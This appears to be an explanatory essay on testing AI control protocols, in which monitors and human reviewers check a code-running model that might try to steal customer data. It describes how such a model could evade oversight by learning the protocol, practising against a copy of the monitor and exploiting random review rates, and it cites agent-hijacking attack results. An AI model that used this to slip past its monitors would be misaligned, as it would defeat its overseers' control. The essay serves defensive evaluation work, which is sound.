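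Suppose a company lets an AI model write and run code on its servers. The company uses the simple protocol described at the start, with a trusted model as the monitor, but the human reviewers also check a random sample of the actions the monitor lets through.

### A claim that a test could refute

Developers can organize the evidence about such a system in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, sketch one for an AI assistant that people might misuse. Their top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not cause more than a threshold amount of expected harm, which the developer could measure in deaths or financial losses per year. They divide this claim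 into smaller, checkable ones. Their attackers are people, but developers can use the same method when the possible attacker is the model.

A good claim for the company would be that in a year of routine software work, the model has less than a 1 percent chance of sending customer data outside the company, even if it has read the protocol and is trying to. This names the harm, the period, the kind of work and the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) similarly recommends that developers state their requirements together with the threat actors and assumptions they have in mind. "The monitor is 95 percent accurate" would be a poor claim because it doesn't mention any harm.

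Different harms need separate results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether instructions hidden in an AI agent's data could make it carry out five malicious tasks. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, but the tasks differed widely in both success rate and consequences. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to send out a user's five largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. The company should report data theft separately from, say, sabotaged code, so that a good average can't hide a high rate of the worse harm.

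### Assumptions to check before any attack

The company's protocol depends on at least four assumptions: reviewers have time to check everything the monitor sends them, they recognize harmful actions, the test tasks resemble the real work, and the model attacks as well in the test as it would in deployment.

The company can check whether its reviewers can handle every flagged action without simulating an attacker. Suppose the reviewers can handle 200 actions a day and the model takes 10,000. If the developers set the threshold on simple website work, where the monitor flags 1 percent of actions, the reviewers receive 100 a day. But if the monitor flags 8 percent of actions during database maintenance, they receive 800 on days when the model does only that. The reviewers will then skip most of them, or someone will raise the threshold, and either way the company is no longer running the protocol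 it tested.

It is harder to check how the model would behave outside the test. Clymer and colleagues make this a separate sub-claim in their safety case, since a model might behave better during an evaluation than afterward. The red team makes the model attack, so the result at least doesn't depend on whether the model would choose to attack.

### What the attacking model may know

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to query it, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. A control protocol needs its own list of what a defender might reveal or withhold, like the one Athalye and colleagues give for image classifiers, which includes the model's weights,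 its training data and the random values it uses.

| Level | What the attacking model receives |
|---|---|
| No information | Only its ordinary tasks and instructions |
| General information | Published descriptions of common kinds of checks |
| Full description | The protocol's rules, thresholds and instructions to reviewers |
| Full description and practice | Also a copy of the monitor, to try actions on before the scored trials |
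| Everything | Also the random choices, such as which actions the reviewers will sample |

The company's claim covers a model that has read the protocol, so the company needs at least the result for attacks made with the full description. If the deployed model can see which of its actions get through, the result for attacks made after practice is more relevant. The last level is useful mainly for finding mistakes in the attacks.

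Comparing results across levels of attacker knowledge can also reveal a weak red team. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so Carlini and colleagues advise testers to investigate when an attack with more knowledge does worse than one with less. If an attack succeeds in 12 percent of trials with general information but 9 percent with the full description, and the gap is too large to be chance, the red team has not used the description well. The company should then report at least 12 percent for both levels.

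### Checking the test itself

If an attack succeeds in 90 percent of trials without the protocol and 5 percent with it, the drop is evidence that the protocol works against that attack. If the attack succeeds in only 6 percent of trials without the protocol, a 5 percent rate with it is very weak evidence, because the model may have been incapable of the harm or the tasks may have been too difficult.

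The developers should also remove one check at a time. If removing the monitor leaves the success rate unchanged, all the protection was coming from the human reviewers or the access limits. Carlini and colleagues recommend similar comparisons, because a part of the system that was never meant to provide security can make an attack fail by accident.

They also suggest trying a new attack on a defense with a known or deliberate flaw. For a control protocol, the developers could plant different flaws in several versions and give these to the red team without revealing the flaws. A team that misses most of the planted flaws has probably missed real ones too. Finding them all would be encouraging but limited evidence, because developers can plant only the kinds of flaws they can think of.

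### A red team with reasons to succeed

Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defenses even though nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks. Designers should still attack their own work, as Vassilev and colleagues recommend, since they know it best and can fix the obvious flaws with little effort. But the result the company reports should come from attacks by other people.

Red team members need a reason to try hard. Clymer and colleagues propose a team whose members own no shares in the developer and gain little from the system's release. Contractors would receive a wage and a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, while members of the public would receive money only for successful attacks. The developer would also drop contractors who do much worse than the others. That keeps the rest motivated, but it could remove someone pursuing an unusual idea that needs more time, which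 conflicts with the diverse team that Clymer and colleagues want.

*IH-Challenge* (2026) offered bounties to 127 remote workers who tried to make language models break their instructions. The bounty for each combination of model and task type increased by $30 for every worker assigned to it, so most bounties were worth $510.

Both people and automated search are useful for finding attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) attacked 12 published defenses of language models and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

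The developers have to stop changing the protocol before the red team starts. If they fix flaws as the team finds them, the team's earlier failed attacks were tested only on versions that no longer exist. The final version will also be tuned to this team's attacks, so any further test with the same attacks will be close to a static one.

Clymer and colleagues can treat their red team's result as a cautious estimate because its members are more skilled than the novices they want to stop. A company testing its protocol against a very capable model may not be able to do the same, since the model could be better at finding flaws than anyone on the team. The company can reduce this gap by having the model design attacks with help from human experts.

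### Reporting the worst strategy

Suppose the red team tries three strategies, which succeed in 2, 5 and 40 percent of trials. The company should report 40 percent rather than the average of about 16 percent. A model that knows the protocol has no reason to choose among the strategies at random, and if it finds the best one, it will use that one every time. The average also depends on how many poor strategies the team tried. Adding seven that never succeed would lower the average to 4.7 percent without making the protocol safer.

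Even 40 percent may be too low if different strategies work on different tasks. Suppose the team ran all three strategies on the same 100 tasks, and the two weaker ones succeeded only on tasks where the strongest failed. Then at least one strategy worked on 47 tasks, and a model that could tell which to use on each task would succeed on 47 percent. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the most successful attack on each example before averaging.

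But chance can also inflate the highest result. If 50 strategies all have a true success rate of 5 percent and the team tries each one 100 times, the best of them will typically appear to succeed about 10 percent of the time. The team should therefore test the winning strategy again on new tasks. CAISI's testers similarly developed their attacks on one set of tasks and measured success on another. With 40 successes in 100 new trials, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 31 to 50 percent.

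The company also has to report how much effort the attack took, because someone who read only the success rate per attempt would greatly underestimate what persistent attackers can do. In *IH-Challenge*, a single attempt against GPT-5-Mini succeeded only 1.5 percent of the time, but the workers succeeded on 36 percent of tasks after an average of about 33 attempts per task. Against a more robust version of the model, they succeeded on 0.4 percent of attempts and on 12 percent of tasks after about 52 attempts per task.

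Effort can also be computing power. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models, reports that more computing power clearly raised the attacker's success rate, both when it made many attempts and when it refined its attacks in response to results. Clymer and colleagues therefore plot harmful requests fulfilled against time spent for each member of the red team. If a curve is still rising when the test ends, the final figure is a lower limit on what the attacker could achieve. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps in an automated attack to see whether the attack improves, and a company could double the red team's time for the same reason.

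### No success in 300 trials

Suppose the red team runs one strategy 300 times and it never succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this happening would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

For p = 1 percent, that probability is about 4.9 percent, and it is smaller for any higher rate. The company can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. For *n* trials without a success, the 95 percent upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

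The limit covers only that strategy, on tasks like the ones in the test. If the team divides the 300 trials among ten strategies, it runs each one 30 times and can show only that each rate is below about 10 percent. Running more trials of these strategies doesn't limit the rate for a strategy nobody tried. The trials also have to be independent. Running the same task 300 times measures how the model's random choices affect the outcome of that task, but not how the strategy would do on other tasks.

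A limit of 1 percent may also be far too high. If a strategy succeeds 1 percent of the time and the model makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰,

or about 99.996 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the company would need a success rate of no more than about one in 19,500. Establishing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 58,000 trials without a success. Red teams that depend on skilled people can't run that many, so a company that expects 1,000 attempts needs some other way to reduce the risk, such as shutting the model down after the first attempt it detects.

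Real attempts are rarely independent. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. It would have been almost 100 percent if every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, so at least one of the attacks must have failed in most or all of its repetitions. A model that learns from failed attempts could do better than it would if its attempts were independent. The company should therefore test some realistic sequences of attempts rather than rely only on multiplying the rates from single attempts.

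### The cost to honest work

A protocol that blocks everything is safe but useless. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to report how a defended classifier performs when it isn't under attack and, if it rejects suspicious inputs, how many normal inputs it rejects at every threshold. The company could run its protocol on a month of ordinary work and report the same measurements.

| Protocol | Success of the worst attack | Honest actions sent to reviewers | Review time per day |
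|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 10% | 1% | 5 hours |
| Strict threshold | 4% | 6% | 30 hours |

These invented figures assume 10,000 actions a day and three minutes per review. Neither version is better on every measure, so the choice depends on how much the company values its reviewers' time and how bad the harm would be. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring such trade-offs together for every new defense, though they admit this makes testing more expensive and comparisons harder.

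Both measurements have to use the same settings. Otherwise a company could test the protocol's security with the strict threshold, measure its effect on ordinary work with the loose one, and report 4 percent and five hours together, although neither threshold gives both results. The company should also report the effect on each type of work separately, because a 6 percent average could mean that the protocol hardly affects routine programming but makes database maintenance impossible. Krum similarly rejected honest workers who had unusual pictures of planes.

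### After a repair

Rerunning the attack that exposed a flaw shows only that the repair stops that attack. In CAISI's experiment, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of these attacks succeeded only 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for the upgraded model, and the best one succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it.

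A repair also affects honest work. A monitor retrained to catch one type of theft may flag more ordinary file transfers, and the extra reviews may leave less time for everything else. So after a repair, the developers need to repeat the attacks, the measurements of overhead, and the checks on ordinary behavior.

Full red-team exercises are expensive, and a company that updates its monitor every week can't run one after each update. It could run automated attacks after small changes and save the full test for larger ones, such as a new model or a new kind of work. This shortcut is reliable only if the small changes don't interact, so the company should still schedule full tests at regular intervals. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment even when the safeguards haven't changed, because new attacks keep appearing.

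In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer keeps testing after release and assumes it will need a month to respond to a rising risk. They chose the month arbitrarily, in place of a cautious estimate. The developer forecasts the risk at least a month ahead so that it can act before the risk passes the threshold. But if a company's red team finds a way to steal customer data that would work today, waiting a month would be hard to justify. The company would have to restrict the model's access until it had repaired and retested the protocol.

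### Secret designs and secret random choices

The company might prefer to hide the protocol from the model and count the secrecy as protection. The case for doing so depends on whether it is hiding the protocol's design or its random choices. The design includes the rules, thresholds and choice of monitor, while the random choices include which actions the reviewers sample.

A protocol's design is hard to keep secret because employees need to know it and a description may end up in a later model's training data. The company may never find out about a leak, and a new design takes time to build and test. A random choice is easier to protect because a computer can replace it instantly. If the computer makes a fresh choice each time, knowing past choices doesn't help anyone predict the next one. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense that instead adds the same secret random numbers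 to a classifier's output every time. An attacker who can predict the normal output can subtract it from the observed output to recover the secret numbers.

Suppose the reviewers check a random 10 percent of the model's actions and always recognize a harmful one. Even if the model knows the rate, it can't know which actions they will check. A single harmful action escapes review 90 percent of the time. The chance that ten harmful actions all escape is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and for 44 actions it is below 1 percent. If a single action could do irreversible damage, the company would have to review a much larger share of such actions, or all of them, before they take effect.

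Randomness can also hide a mistake in the attack. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to hold the random choices fixed and confirm that the attack then succeeds. If it fails, testers should look for errors in the attack before crediting the randomness. An attack may also work for almost every random choice, as the decoy attack on Divide-and-Conquer did, and then randomness provides hardly any protection.

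Hiding a design can still help, as it did for AFA, but attackers can also succeed without knowing the details. CAISI's new attacks, designed for a simulated office, also worked in three other simulated settings. In a later competition, described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, some families of attacks worked across many models and scenarios. Attacks that defeated more robust models were especially likely to work on less robust ones.

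The company should therefore base its main safety claim on a model that knows the full design but not the random choices. It can report the lower success rate of a less informed model separately, along with its evidence that the deployed model lacks the information. It can also keep the design confidential as an extra precaution, as long as the red team and outside assessors see all of it. The AI Security Institute accepts that developers may need to withhold commercially sensitive details from some parties, but it considers third parties important for gathering or judging the evidence.

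### Worst cases and realistic attackers

One objection to this approach is that it assumes an unrealistically strong attacker. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind and full knowledge a very strong assumption, justified mainly as a test of the worst case. A company that always prepares for the worst case may also give up a lot of useful work to prevent attacks that will never happen. Carlini and colleagues accept that if attacks are very unlikely and errors do little harm, a defense may not be worth any loss of ordinary accuracy.

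Clymer and colleagues assume a realistic attacker, a novice with less than $30,000, and estimate how much time such people would be willing to spend. If getting past the safeguards takes longer than the assistant would save them, most will give up. This reasoning suits human attackers, as does the argument that nobody would buy 250 million phones to attack a keyboard app.

Hours of effort are a poor measure of what would stop the model when it is the attacker, because it is already inside the system and risks only detection when it tries something. The company should count how many attempts the model can make before the protocol detects one.

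Some worst-case assumptions would still be absurd. A model that could predict every random choice and had the reviewers' passwords would defeat almost any protocol, so testing against it would not help the company choose between two designs. The company has to exclude such abilities explicitly from the threat model and verify that the AI model lacks them.

Within those limits, the company should look for the worst case, because ordinary testing is poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure. An attacker looks for the failure directly and may need only one. The company can then estimate risk by combining the worst-case success rate with realistic assumptions, such as how often the model would have an opportunity to attack. I would put more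 weight on the worst case if the harm is irreversible or the company expects to install a more capable model soon.

### When the red team finds nothing

A red team may find nothing because the protocol has no serious flaw, or because the team lacked skill or time, made a mistake in its attacks or failed to get the model to try hard. The more likely the team was to find a flaw if there was one, the more a clean result should reassure the company.

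Suppose the developers think there is a 50 percent chance that the protocol has a serious flaw, and that the red team would find such a flaw 80 percent of the time. The chance that there is a flaw and the team misses it is then 0.5 · 0.2 = 10 percent, and the chance that there is no flaw is 50 percent. After a clean test, the probability of a flaw is therefore 10/60, or about 17 percent. If the team would find only 30 percent of serious flaws, the probability after a clean test is 35/85, or about 41 percent, only slightly lower than the original 50 percent.

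The planted flaws let the company roughly estimate what share of flaws the team finds, although real flaws are probably harder to find. A larger effort also helps. In the competition that CAISI describes, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models. A few people testing for a short time might well have found no successful attack against the most robust models.

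More testing cannot remove all doubt. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of an undesired behavior, some input will trigger it. They still consider testing worthwhile because it can eliminate many attacks and make the rest too difficult for most attackers. When the stakes are high, they suggest, organizations may need other measures. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that some doubt typically remains in a safety case even when strong evidence supports many of its parts.

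One such measure is to limit what the model can do. The company could run it on a computer that has no network connection and holds no customer data. The company would then have to verify the isolation and check any code that leaves the computer. But its claim about data theft, like DRACO's guarantee, would depend much less on whether anyone had thought of the right attack.
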